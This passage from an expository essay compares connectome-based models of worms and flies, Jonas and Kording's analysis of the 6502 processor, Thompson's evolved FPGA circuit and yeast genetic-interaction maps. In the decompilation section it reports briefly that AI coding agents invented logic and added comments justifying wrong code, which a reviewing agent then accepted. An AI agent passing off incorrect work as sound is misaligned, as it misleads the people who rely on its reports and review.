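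The shuffling test is strong evidence that the actual wiring matters. The result is harder to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which also refitted the strengths but still found a poor match. That fit relied on simplifying assumptions, and the most likely explanation is that they were bad. If so, the wires carry most of the signals, and a model can reproduce them once it has learned suitable strengths from recordings.

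But neuropeptides may still be important. Nearly every neuron can reach nearly every other through a few wired connections, so a model with only those connections may be able to imitate a neuropeptide signal by routing it through other neurons. Creamer told The Transmitter that wireless signalling may be very important for individual connections, and that variability between animals could hide some of it. For a particular pair such as RID and its targets, I expect the mutants to be more informative than the model, because the experimenters removed the mechanism itself.

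A good fit also does not make the wiring diagram easy to interpret. In *How a neural network's signaling relates to its structure*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues compared the wiring and the measured signals as two networks and found that most of the features network scientists look for differ greatly between them. Neurons that cluster in the wiring mostly do not cluster in the signalling, except in the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, whose neurons form a separate group in both. The wiring constrains the signals, but outside a few simple regions people have to calculate its effects because they cannot see them just by looking at the diagram.

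### A plan to measure the whole worm

In *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) propose to collect everything needed to simulate the worm's nervous system. Engineers can simulate a computer chip if they know how its transistors connect and how each one responds to its inputs. Haspel and colleagues want a similar description of the worm, with an input-output function for every neuron and muscle cell. Each function would give the cell's activity over time based on the activity of the cells that influence it, and would account for neuropeptides and the animal's internal state as well as synapses. They would then connect all the functions to a simulated body in a simulated environment.

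Haspel and colleagues argue that passive recording is not enough, because two neurons can be active together without either influencing the other. Experimenters have to stimulate neurons, alone and in combination, and record the effects. One version of the plan uses worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of carrying a light-sensitive protein. A flash of light over the whole worm then activates about two neurons on average, a different set in each worm. They estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that they would need about 900,000 seconds (250 hours) of recording, such as 1,000 seconds from each of 900 worms. A single automated set-up could process about 50,000 worms a year.

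Their standard for success is that a group of, say, 1,000 simulated worms should react to any stimulation in the same way as a group of real ones, including the variation between individuals. The simulated worms should crawl, turn, feed, defecate and lay eggs, and the males should mate. The minimum requirements leave out learning because it takes longer than the planned recordings.

The plan's weak point is the number of possible input combinations. Haspel and colleagues expect to test every pair of neurons and densely sample the possible inputs to each cell. But in Emmons's 2024 analysis, the command interneurons, which help control crawling, each receive connections from about 48 cells on average. If each of those cells could only be on or off, one neuron would have 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, possible input patterns. Ramaswamy has derived a formal bound on the number of experiments this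 kind of problem can require. The plan can therefore succeed only if neurons respond regularly enough that a model fitted to a small sample of patterns also correctly predicts responses to the rest. That may well be true, but nobody has shown it for the whole worm.

Earlier attempts lacked the data to get anywhere near this problem. OpenWorm, an open-source project to simulate the worm, had good models of the muscles and the physics of swimming, but little information about how the neurons affect one another. Haspel and colleagues conclude that "data was the limiting factor all along".

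By 2026 the dataset still did not exist, although the tools did. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, an essay supporting the same programme, calls the available datasets too small for a whole-worm model and notes that the wiring, gene activity and neural recordings came from different worms. Some models of parts of the worm work fairly well. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) simulates a core group of neurons that control the motor neurons, with input from more than a hundred others, and reproduces the seemingly random switches between forward and backward crawling. This is still far from the full range of behaviour that Haspel and colleagues ask for.

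### Predicting the fly's motion detectors

The fruit fly has well over 100,000 neurons, and nobody can yet record all of them while keeping track of which is which. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues still successfully predicted how neurons in part of the visual system respond to light, using a model built without any recordings of neural activity.

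The researchers simulated 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections taken from the connectome. They did not know how quickly each neuron reacts, what its resting voltage is or how strong a single synapse is. But because the fly's eye consists of hundreds of nearly identical units, and the circuit behind them repeats in columns, they assumed that all neurons of a type are alike and that the strength of a connection is proportional to its number of synapses. This left 734 unknown numbers, compared with more than a million without the connectome.

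To set those numbers, they trained the network on a task that the real circuit seems to perform. They showed it video and adjusted the numbers until a small additional network, the decoder, could read off the direction and speed of movement at each point in the image. Detecting motion requires comparing one moment with another, and the decoder received the neurons' activity at only a single instant, so the simulated fly circuit had to do the comparing.

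The team trained 50 versions, which ended up with different parameter values, and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies of real flies. Some neurons respond more strongly when the light gets brighter and others when it gets darker. Experiments had established this preference for 32 of the cell types, and the typical prediction of the ten models was right for all of them. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5, the two best-known families of motion-detecting neurons, detect motion and that the neurons feeding into them do not.

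In further tests, models with the full connectome but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted the brightness preferences correctly, so those preferences follow largely from the wiring and the signs of the synapses. These models were poor at predicting which neurons detect motion, and in which direction. Training on the task fixed that, but only when the models included the wiring between individual neurons, and not just which types of neuron connect to which.

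This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to understand a brain from its connectome, but the circuit is a favourable case. Its repeated columns make the parts nearly exchangeable, as in a magnet, whereas most types of neuron in the worm have just two members, one on the left and one on the right. Neuroscientists also already had a good idea of what the circuit was for, which made it possible to choose a suitable training task. That isn't possible for an interneuron whose function nobody knows.

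### Many circuits, one behaviour

The variety among the 50 trained models illustrates the general problem that circuits with different internal properties can do the same thing. The classic demonstration comes from crabs and lobsters, in which a small group of neurons produces a steady rhythm that moves the stomach muscles. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, varying the synapse strengths and the cells' electrical properties. Versions with very different settings produced virtually indistinguishable rhythms.

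For example, suppose a sensor drives neuron A, which drives a muscle. Neuron A's activity is g times the sensor's signal, and the muscle's contraction is h times neuron A's activity. In an animal with g = 1 and h = 6 and an animal with g = 6 and h = 1, the muscle always contracts by six times the signal, so watching the animals' behavior would not distinguish them. But an experimenter who sets neuron A's activity to 1 directly will see a contraction of 6 in the first animal and 1 in the second.

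The example also shows why averaging over animals can be a mistake. In the example, g and h each average 3.5, and an animal with those values would contract its muscle by 12.25 times the signal, about twice as much as either real animal. This matters for Haspel and colleagues' plan to pool data from many worms. They propose to measure the variation between worms too, but they would have to record which values occur together in the same animal, not just the range of each value.

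Recording the right neurons can remove much of the ambiguity. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) studied this with pairs of artificial networks. A "teacher" network represents the real brain. A "student" network has the same wiring but starts with different cell properties, and learns to reproduce the teacher's activity. The wiring alone often did not determine the student's internal activity, which could differ from the teacher's even when the student did the same task. A talk abstract published by World Wide (2024), a seminar site, reports that recordings from a small subset of neurons can make the student's activity match the teacher's, including in unrecorded neurons. The theory also indicates which neurons are most worth recording. In the toy example, one recording of neuron A determines both g and h.

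How small the subset can be depends on the network, and a real brain may be harder to predict than a teacher whose cells follow the same equations as the student's. Still, if experimenters know the wiring and their equations are roughly right, they may be able to predict the activity of the whole network by recording only some of its cells.

For some purposes, the details of individual neurons may not be the right thing to measure. Brennan and Proekt, in *A quantitative model of conserved macroscopic dynamics predicts future motor commands*, modelled the activity of the worm's nervous system as a whole and could predict, up to 30 seconds ahead, the commands that control crawling. According to eLife's *Why a brain is more than the sum of its parts*, a summary of the work, averaging the activity of single neurons across worms had scrambled the information about behaviour, but a model of the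 overall activity built on one set of worms worked on another. The model predicts behaviour without explaining much of the mechanism, but its success suggests that at least some of the worm's behaviour has a description far shorter than a list of 302 input-output functions.

### The digital sphinx

If different circuits can produce the same behaviour, realistic behaviour is weak evidence that a simulated brain is correct. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) made this point in *The digital sphinx* with an obviously wrong model. They connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fruit fly body and got the body to walk like a fly.

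The fly's body had 148 sensors, which reported the angles of its legs and body and how these were changing. Brunton and colleagues fed these signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons in random mixtures, ignoring what each neuron normally senses. Activity then spread through the worm's connectome to its 140 motor neurons. A separate artificial network, the motor decoder, converted their activity into commands for the 42 actuators that moved the fly's six legs. The researchers left the worm's synapses unchanged and trained only the decoder, rewarding it when the legs moved like those of real flies.

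The result walked realistically, with the right joint angles and coordination between the legs. But worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons controlling its legs than a worm has neurons in total. All the learning took place in the decoder, which needed only a sufficiently varied set of signals. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's. The walking was therefore no evidence that the model had captured anything about how either animal's nervous system works.

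They intended this as a warning, since some people had begun calling connectome-driven virtual animals brain "emulations" or "uploads". The warning does not make every trained model of a connectome worthless. Lappalainen and colleagues also trained their model, and even adjusted the properties of the simulated neurons, which Brunton and colleagues say would have made the sphinx worse. But Lappalainen and colleagues compared individual neurons with recordings they had not used in training, and found that the predictions got worse when they removed detail from the wiring. Creamer and colleagues likewise tested their model on new worms and with shuffled connections. The sphinx has no real neurons to match, and if Brunton and colleagues are right about the random network, shuffling its connections would not change how it walks.

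### What would remain after complete measurement

Much of what researchers don't understand about the worm is clearly due to missing measurements. Nobody has measured all the connection strengths, signs and delays in even one animal, or knows how they change with the animal's state. There are also almost no data on what happens when several neurons are active together. When researchers have added information of this kind, their predictions have improved. Even more data are missing for the fly, although its visual system is repetitive, so researchers can work with fewer measurements there.

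With all of this, biologists could predict what a worm will do and simulate any experiment on it, but they would not necessarily have a compact explanation of its behaviour. Haspel and colleagues describe a validated simulation as only the first step, which researchers would then use to work out how neural activity relates to functions such as decisions and memory. They list as an open question whether a small number of principles can summarise the dynamics. They also suggest fitting the input-output functions with deep learning, perhaps with transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The finished simulation would then be a large trained network itself, and researchers might know every number in it without being able to explain briefly why the worm turns left.

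Some parts of the worm would probably be easy to explain. Researchers explained the touch response and the crawling circuit using a wiring diagram and a laser, and Brennan and Proekt's work suggests that the overall pattern of activity is simpler than the individual neurons. The densely connected circuits of the head may also have a short explanation that will become obvious once someone has measured the strengths of the connections, or they may have no short explanation. The existing data cannot settle this, because both measurements and methods are still missing. Jonas and Kording got around this problem by testing neuroscientists' methods on a microprocessor, for which engineers already know every transistor and wire.

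## Two chips: one designed, one evolved

The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I, an early home computer, and a nearly identical chip ran the Atari games console. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) analysed the 6502 as if it were an unfamiliar animal and compared the results with what engineers know about the chip.

A group called Visual6502 had already mapped it. They removed the casing with hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced 3,510 transistors and their connections, partly by computer and partly by hand. (A transistor is a switch that an electrical signal turns on or off.) The group inferred from the circuit's layout another 1,018 transistors, which keep wires at a high voltage by default. A simulator based on this map calculates the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and is accurate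 enough to run the original games. It produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

Jonas and Kording treated each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as a behaviour. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play them and had no joystick, so the recordings show the games starting up. Even so, no neuroscientist has data this complete for any animal.

### What the neuroscience methods found

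Jonas and Kording first analyzed the chip's wiring, using an algorithm they had written earlier to sort neurons into types by their connections. They ran it on the area around three of the chip's registers, small stores that each hold one number. It found several groups of transistors, such as those that keep a value from one clock tick to the next and those that turn a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1. These groups are real patterns in the layout, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and finding the groups did not explain how the processor works.

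Jonas and Kording then performed ablations, disabling one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still got far enough to draw its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Disabling any one of another 200 stopped two games, and any one of a further 186 stopped just one. Disabling any one of the rest, about 45 per cent of the transistors, made no difference.

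Some of the chip's transistors are necessary for Donkey Kong but not for the other two games. A neuroscientist who found a cell that was necessary for only one of three behaviours might call it specialised, but each of these transistors is part of something like an adder, which any game can use. They probably look specific to Donkey Kong because it is the only one of the three games that needs a certain operation while starting up. The experiment also disabled only single transistors, not any of the 6.2 million possible pairs. If two transistors can each replace the other, disabling them one at a time makes both look unnecessary.

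Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning curve, a graph of how strongly it responds to different values of something, such as the brightness of a light. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a nerve impulse and plotted the number of impulses against the brightness of the latest pixel in Space Invaders. They show five of the few transistors that had strong tuning curves, and engineers know that none of the five is directly related to the pixel's brightness. The curves probably arise because both the transistors' activity and the screen's brightness vary between stages of the game.

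The correlations between transistors were just as misleading. Over the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders, nearly all pairs in a sample of 64 transistors were very weakly correlated, yet treating the transistors as independent gave badly wrong predictions of how often many of them switched on together. Weak correlations add up across many transistors. If every pair among 64 equally variable transistors had a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation of the number switched on would be about twice what independence implies. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise and strong collective correlation in the brain, and often hope to learn from it how neurons interact. But the chip produces this pattern with simple switches, so the pattern is a poor clue to the mechanism.

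Brain scanners and some electrodes pick up the combined activity of many neurons, so Jonas and Kording also averaged the switching over patches of the chip. Each patch had its own rhythms, and the mix of frequencies resembled a brain's. Some neuroscientists think such a mix is a sign that the brain keeps itself near a critical point, like a magnet at its transition temperature. That explanation is very unlikely for a processor, whose rhythms are by-products of the computation.

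They then used these averages to test Granger causality, a common way of estimating which brain regions influence which. Region X "Granger-causes" region Y if X's past activity helps to predict Y's future activity better than Y's own past does alone. Jonas and Kording applied the method to five regions of the chip. It correctly found that the decoder, which interprets instructions, affects the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero. It also correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Donkey Kong it found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, perhaps because both respond to the same instructions, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Nobody could have told which results were right without the designers' knowledge of the chip.

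The last analysis applied dimension reduction to all 3,510 transistors at once. This method looks for a few signals whose weighted sums approximately reproduce the activity of each transistor. Jonas and Kording chose six signals, because six gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals that engineers already know about. Two of the six closely matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and a third matched the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. The method found something true and important about the chip, but it did not show what the chip reads and writes, or what it calculates in between.

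None of this amounts to the explanation that engineering students learn, in which the processor repeats one short cycle. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (for instance, by adding the numbers in two registers), and moves on to the next.

### Is a chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain differs from a processor in many ways. Neurons are slower than transistors, have far more inputs and work in parallel on a much larger scale, and they evolved without a designer. But many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. It has a clear architecture, one type of transistor, no randomness and only a few thousand parts, and an experimenter can manipulate any of them. Jonas and Kording therefore see little reason to think that the same methods would give more meaningful results on brains.

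I find this convincing for the correlations and rhythms, because the chip shows that these patterns can appear without the mechanisms people infer from them. It is less convincing for ablation, which helped explain how the worm crawls. But the biologists who used it there had a specific hypothesis and a simple behaviour to test it on, which Jonas and Kording did not have.

The tests were also fairly basic. Jonas and Kording call the methods "classic", describe their own use of them as naive, and acknowledge that newer techniques might do better. Their dimension reduction, for example, could find only linear relationships, but transistors also have important nonlinear ones. The study shows that more data would not make these methods work, since they failed with complete data. It doesn't rule out that another neuroscience method could explain a processor.

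The choice of games is a more serious problem because a game mixes many kinds of operation as it starts up. Jonas and Kording reply that even simple tasks for animals involve attention, several senses and much else, and that isolating a single computation in a brain is extremely difficult. But they agree that ablation would have been more informative if the chip had kept repeating one mathematical operation. The map already determines how the chip would run such a program, so they lacked a method rather than a measurement.

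If Haspel and colleagues complete their plan to measure the whole worm, they will have roughly what Jonas and Kording had when they started.

### Why engineers understand the processor

Engineers built the 6502 in layers, and each layer can be described without mentioning the layer below. At the bottom, a few transistors form a logic gate. A NAND gate, for example, has two inputs and outputs 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. Someone who knows this rule can use the gate without knowing about the transistors inside it.

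A few gates make a one-bit adder. Its inputs are two binary digits and a carry from the column to the right, as in addition on paper. The sum digit is 1 if an odd number of the three inputs are 1, and the carry to the next column is 1 if at least two of them are. The inputs have only eight possible combinations, so a student can check them all by hand.

Eight of these adders in a row can add two eight-digit binary numbers. The row has 17 inputs, counting the first carry, and therefore 2¹⁷ = 131,072 possible input patterns. The final carry can depend on all 17 inputs together, so the interaction order is high. But nobody has to go through every pattern, because the rule for one column and the instruction to pass the carry to the next column explain every output.

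The adder is part of the arithmetic unit, which responds to decoded instructions, and the instructions make up programs such as Donkey Kong. Engineers know how each module's outputs depend on its inputs, and many students could suggest several ways to build the same module. (The economist Herbert Simon called systems whose modules interact only weakly with one another "nearly decomposable".)

Designers have to work to keep the layers separate. A real transistor has a continuous range of voltages and takes time to change. Designers of digital chips make sure that signals end up clearly high or low, and the clock gives the signals time to settle before the next step. As long as this works, the exact voltages and delays do not affect the answer, so people working on the layers above can ignore them.

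Jonas and Kording did not try methods designed to find hierarchical structure. They suggest that such methods might do better, and point out that someone who knew that processors contain adders could search for one.

### Working back from a finished program

Software also has layers, and by 2026 AI systems had become good at recovering them. Programmers write source code with named functions and variables, and often comments for other programmers. A program called a compiler translates the source code into the numerical instructions a processor runs, and most of the names and comments are lost. Customers usually receive only these instructions, and decompilation means working back from them to source code.

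Hobbyists have long done this with video games so that they can modify them or run them on newer machines. Many aim for a "matching" decompilation, which is source code that the original compiler turns into exactly the same machine instructions. *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* (Willison, 2025) describes one developer's work on a matching decompilation of a 1999 snowboarding game. The developer studies the game's machine instructions, works out what they do and writes source code that reproduces them.

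Decompiling a game of moderate size used to take several people years. On 15 October 2026 decomp.dev, a website that tracked such projects, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. Its administrator, quoted as Encounter in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026), wrote that AI could greatly speed up decompilation with the right guidance and code review. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on a benchmark of tasks that involve analysing finished programs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0 per cent at the first attempt and 99.2 per cent within four. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9 and 68.7 per cent.

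Matching suits AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, because a computer can check the result. The agent compiles its code and compares the output byte by byte with the original, which serves as an answer key. If they differ, it changes the code and tries again, for hours if necessary, without a person judging each attempt. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* calls this answer key "the whole trick", but also credits better tools and the volunteers whose five or six years of work the agents are often just finishing.

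*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes three months of using AI agents to decompile a first-person shooter without an answer key. In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They got through about 80 per cent of the game, which started, displayed its menu and loaded its maps. The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some logic, left out other parts, and replaced simple memory lookups with a method that was orders of magnitude slower. The reviewing agent often accepted these changes because comments in the code offered reasons for them.

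Heumann concluded that the agents needed an automatic test of whether each function matched the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that 83 per cent of the functions in the game, Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2, now match byte for byte.

An exact match proves that the new code does the same thing as the old, but not that anyone can follow it. The developer quoted by Willison therefore also wants code that a programmer of the period might have written, which is much harder to test automatically. Anyone decompiling a program has the advantage of knowing that a readable version once existed, because people wrote it. They also know what each machine instruction does and how programmers usually organise their work. Jonas and Kording's analyses used no comparable knowledge about processors.

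### A circuit from artificial evolution

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that nobody designed. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, produced it with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to candidate circuits and keeps the ones that work best. He ran the algorithm on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit can be changed by writing new settings to its memory.

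The chip had 64 × 64 cells, and Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of it. Each cell could exchange signals with its four neighbours and combine its inputs in various ways. A string of 1,800 bits (ones and zeros) specified what the 100 cells did and how they were connected, so there were 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 10⁵⁴².

The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Each tone was a square wave, a voltage that jumps between high and low. The task would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson did not provide a clock or any other components outside the chip. A signal passes through a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

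Thompson started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip and played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones, with a small correction so that a circuit that copied its input to its output would score zero. Earlier attempts had failed because they only recorded whether the output was above or below a threshold, so slight improvements didn't raise the score.

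The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 were offspring of strings chosen at random, with higher-scoring strings more likely to be chosen. The top string had, on average, twice as many offspring as the middle one. In 70 per cent of cases the algorithm cut two parents at the same point and joined the first part of one to the second part of the other. It then flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.

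The best circuit in the first generation gave a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations the best circuit mostly copied the input, and after 650 it had begun to respond differently to the two tones. By about generation 4,100 the output looked perfect to Thompson on an oscilloscope. He stopped at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks and about 250,000 tests of five seconds each.

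### The cells that should not have mattered

To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output, which left about half of the cells and wires. A program then picked cells at random and "clamped" them, fixing their output at 0 or 1. If performance dropped, the program released the cell. Otherwise, it left the cell clamped and tried another. Some cells in one corner each had an effect too small for the program to detect, but clamping all of them together caused a noticeable drop. To work out which of these the circuit needed, Thompson had to watch the oscilloscope for several minutes after each change.

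The working circuit had only 32 cells, and Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would have needed significantly more silicon. Some of the cells he could not clamp without disrupting the circuit had no path to its output. One cell's output was not connected to anything, yet clamping that cell severely disrupted the circuit. These cells must have been affecting their neighbours in some way that did not appear in the circuit diagram, perhaps through the shared power supply or electromagnetic fields.

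The circuit also depended on its physical surroundings. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C the chip had experienced during the experiment, but made mistakes when Thompson heated it to 43 °C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the final population to another corner of the same chip, the previously best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score. Another circuit in the population was almost perfect there, and evolution restored perfect performance within 100 generations. The original circuit also worked less well on a second chip of the same model.

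A human designer avoids such problems by dividing a system into parts, restricting how the parts interact, and repeating this at higher levels. Thompson points out that people need these restrictions to calculate what the circuit will do. The evolutionary algorithm did not need them, because it tested each circuit directly on the chip.

### How much of the mechanism could be found

Thompson and Paul Layzell later worked out much of how the circuit operates. They first drew it as if all its cells were ordinary logic gates, which gave a diagram with three parts, A, B and C. Each part has loops that feed a gate's output back to its own input. According to the diagram, a high input would force all the loops in A and B into fixed states within 20 nanoseconds. Part C, which supplies the output, would then probably settle too.

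The output changed only immediately after the input fell from high to low, and it reached the right value within 200 nanoseconds. A single high pulse was enough for the circuit to distinguish the tones. The pulses last 500 microseconds in the slow tone and 50 in the fast one, so the circuit was responding to pulse length. Yet according to the diagram, nothing happened inside the circuit during almost all of each pulse.

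Thompson and Layzell checked this with several physical measurements. Chips of this type use power mainly when their voltages change, and the power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also connected internal signals to the outside of the chip one at a time. This sometimes stopped the circuit from working, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit still worked, and found no activity during the pulse. In case very short signals were circulating unnoticed, they built a detector from two spare cells, but it found none.

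They also tried to reproduce the circuit. A digital simulation never distinguished the tones, even when they varied the delays and added stray capacitance (small, unintended stores of electric charge). A version built from separate chips also failed.

Thompson and Layzell also examined the circuit's ancestors, going back to the first one that had responded to the tones at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor had an identical logic diagram but always oscillated at the same frequency. The two differed in such things as where a cell took an input it did not use. So the logic diagram must have left out something the circuit needed.

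In the final circuit, part A starts to oscillate when the pulse ends, and the first 100 nanoseconds of oscillation depend on the pulse's length. Parts B and C turn this brief difference into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell could reproduce this last stage in a simulation, and found that it relies on precise delays in the signals from A. This explained how cells with no path to the output could still affect it. They lie on or beside the route of those signals, and interfering with them has a similar effect to changing the delays.

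They could not find out how the length of a pulse affects the state part A starts in afterwards, but they guessed that a charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere on the chip during the pulse. The analysis did show that the circuit is very unlikely to develop a fault after running normally for a long time, because the high half of every wave resets its logic. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that Layzell and a colleague named Bird also found many of their evolved oscillator circuits impenetrable, including some that worked by legitimate means.

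### When a record is complete

The records of the two chips look equally complete. One gives every transistor in the 6502 and its connections, and the other gives all 1,800 bits of Thompson's circuit. A simulation built from the 6502 record runs the original games. This is much better evidence than the digital sphinx's walking, because the simulator's wiring came from photographs of the chip, not from training on the games. A simulation built from the record of Thompson's circuit could not perform the real circuit's only task.

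For the 6502, a record of which transistors are on or off is complete, because its designers made sure that finer electrical details would not matter. Jonas and Kording had all the facts they needed but lacked a method. Thompson's circuit had no such constraint, so a record at the same level of detail omitted part of the mechanism. Finding and measuring the right electrical quantity in part A might complete the explanation.

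Thompson and Layzell explained more of their circuit with an incomplete record than Jonas and Kording did with a complete one. Thompson and Layzell's circuit was much smaller and had a single, simple task, and they could disable its cells in combination and compare it with its ancestors.

Natural selection, like Thompson's algorithm, tests physical objects, not diagrams of them. Biologists therefore cannot assume that a list of parts and connections includes everything that matters. In the worm, neuropeptides carry signals outside the mapped connections, much as some of Thompson's cells affected the output without a connected path to it.

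## Genes and proteins: measuring every combination

Jonas and Kording disabled the 6502's transistors only one at a time, so they could not detect two transistors that back each other up. Geneticists have gone beyond disabling single genes in baker's yeast, which has about 6,000 genes. They have disabled most of them in pairs and a small sample in threes. Biochemists have tested nearly every possible combination of amino acids at a few sites in single proteins.

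These experiments test for epistasis, where the effect of one mutation depends on another. *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* (2025) points out that identifying such an interaction requires first deciding what the two mutations would do together if they did not interact. For growth, geneticists usually multiply the two effects. If one mutation shrinks a yeast colony to 90 per cent of its normal size and another shrinks it to 80 per cent, a colony with both should reach 72 per cent. The interaction is negative if the colony is smaller than that, say 40 per cent, and positive if it is larger, say 80 per cent.

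### Disabling genes in pairs

Deleting any one of roughly 1,000 yeast genes kills the cell, and deleting any one of about 1,000 others slows its growth. Deleting any one of the rest has little effect, at least in a laboratory, largely because other genes compensate. Testing genes one at a time therefore reveals little about what most of them do.

In 2016 Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues, in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, reported the results of disabling most of the genes in pairs. They used an automated system to cross mutant strains with one another. Since yeast cannot survive without its essential genes, they used versions of those genes that work only partly at the temperature of the experiment. They made more than 23 million double mutants covering 5,416 genes, and compared the growth of each with what the two single mutants predicted.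 (This is more than the number of gene pairs, partly because they made several versions of many essential genes.)

They found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions, but most pairs did not interact. The average gene had negative interactions with about 2 per cent of the genes tested and positive ones with about 1 per cent. Essential genes had about five times as many interactions as the others.

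The most useful result was each gene's pattern of interactions, because genes with similar patterns tend to do similar jobs. When Costanzo and colleagues grouped genes by this similarity, the smallest groups matched known protein complexes and pathways. These combined into larger groups that matched processes such as DNA repair, and those combined into groups that matched parts of the cell such as the nucleus. The team recovered much of the cell's organisation by measuring only growth.

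The team also used the map to predict gene functions that biologists did not yet know. One essential gene, then called only YJR141W, had a pattern like those of genes that help to finish the ends of RNA messages. When the team disrupted it, the cell made mistakes in this step.

About 1,000 genes had few interactions, and their interaction patterns were uninformative. Costanzo and colleagues suggest that these genes' connections may appear only in other environments or strains. Even a table of every gene pair would therefore be complete only for the conditions of the experiment.

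### Disabling genes in threes

Six thousand genes form about 18 million pairs and about 36 billion triples. Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions*, tested a sample of the triples. They chose 151 pairs of genes with a wide range of properties on the earlier map, plus 31 others for comparison, and crossed the resulting double mutants with 1,182 single mutants selected to represent the whole genome. This gave 195,666 triple mutants. They also measured the corresponding double mutants, since a triple mutant may grow badly only because two of its mutations interact.

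After accounting for the effects of gene pairs, they found 3,196 negative three-gene interactions. About two thirds of these made an existing pair interaction worse, and the other third connected genes that had shown no interaction in pairs. The new connections often linked different processes. For example, a strain lacking *MDY2* and *MTC1*, two genes connected with moving material around the cell, grew worse than expected when it also lost certain genes for copying and repairing DNA.

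Three-gene interactions were on average about 25 per cent weaker than pair interactions and, by the team's estimate, about a third as common among the combinations tested. But there are 2,000 times as many triples as pairs, so Kuzmin and colleagues estimate that yeast has on the order of 100 million negative three-gene interactions, over 100 times the number for pairs. They extrapolated this total from 151 pairs. They also estimate that their test misses about 40 per cent of real interactions and that about 20 per cent of the interactions it detects are false. They think the total is more likely to be too low than too high.

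Testing every triple would take about 184,000 studies of this size. There are also about 54 trillion groups of four genes, and some traits depend on even larger groups. In *Genetic Interactions Involving Five or More Genes Contribute to a Complex Trait*, Taylor and Ehrenreich (2014) traced an unusual colony shape in yeast to five places in the genome that produce it together.

So most of these measurements are missing and will stay missing. But the pair map can help geneticists choose which triples to test, because the pairs of genes with the most similar patterns on the map tended to have the most three-gene interactions.

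### Single, pair and higher terms

For a small enough set of mutations, researchers can measure all the combinations. They can then write the results as a sum of terms of increasing interaction order. Suppose that a protein has n sites, each of which is either in its original state (x = 0) or mutated (x = 1). Any measured property f can be written as

f = a₀ + Σ aᵢxᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ aᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ + …

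The sums run over single sites, pairs, triples and so on. A pair term counts only when both sites are mutated, because otherwise one of the x's is zero. As with the lamp and its ten switches, there are as many terms as combinations, so the formula can fit any results. It is a compact explanation only if most of the terms are small enough to drop. With 16 sites, the full formula has 65,536 terms, but stopping at pairs leaves 137.

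The table below gives invented measurements for a protein with three sites, and two ways of breaking them down into terms.

| Mutated sites | Measurement | Term relative to the original protein | Term relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 17 |
| 1 | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 14 | −4 | 0 |
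| 1, 2 and 3 | 30 | 8 | 1 |

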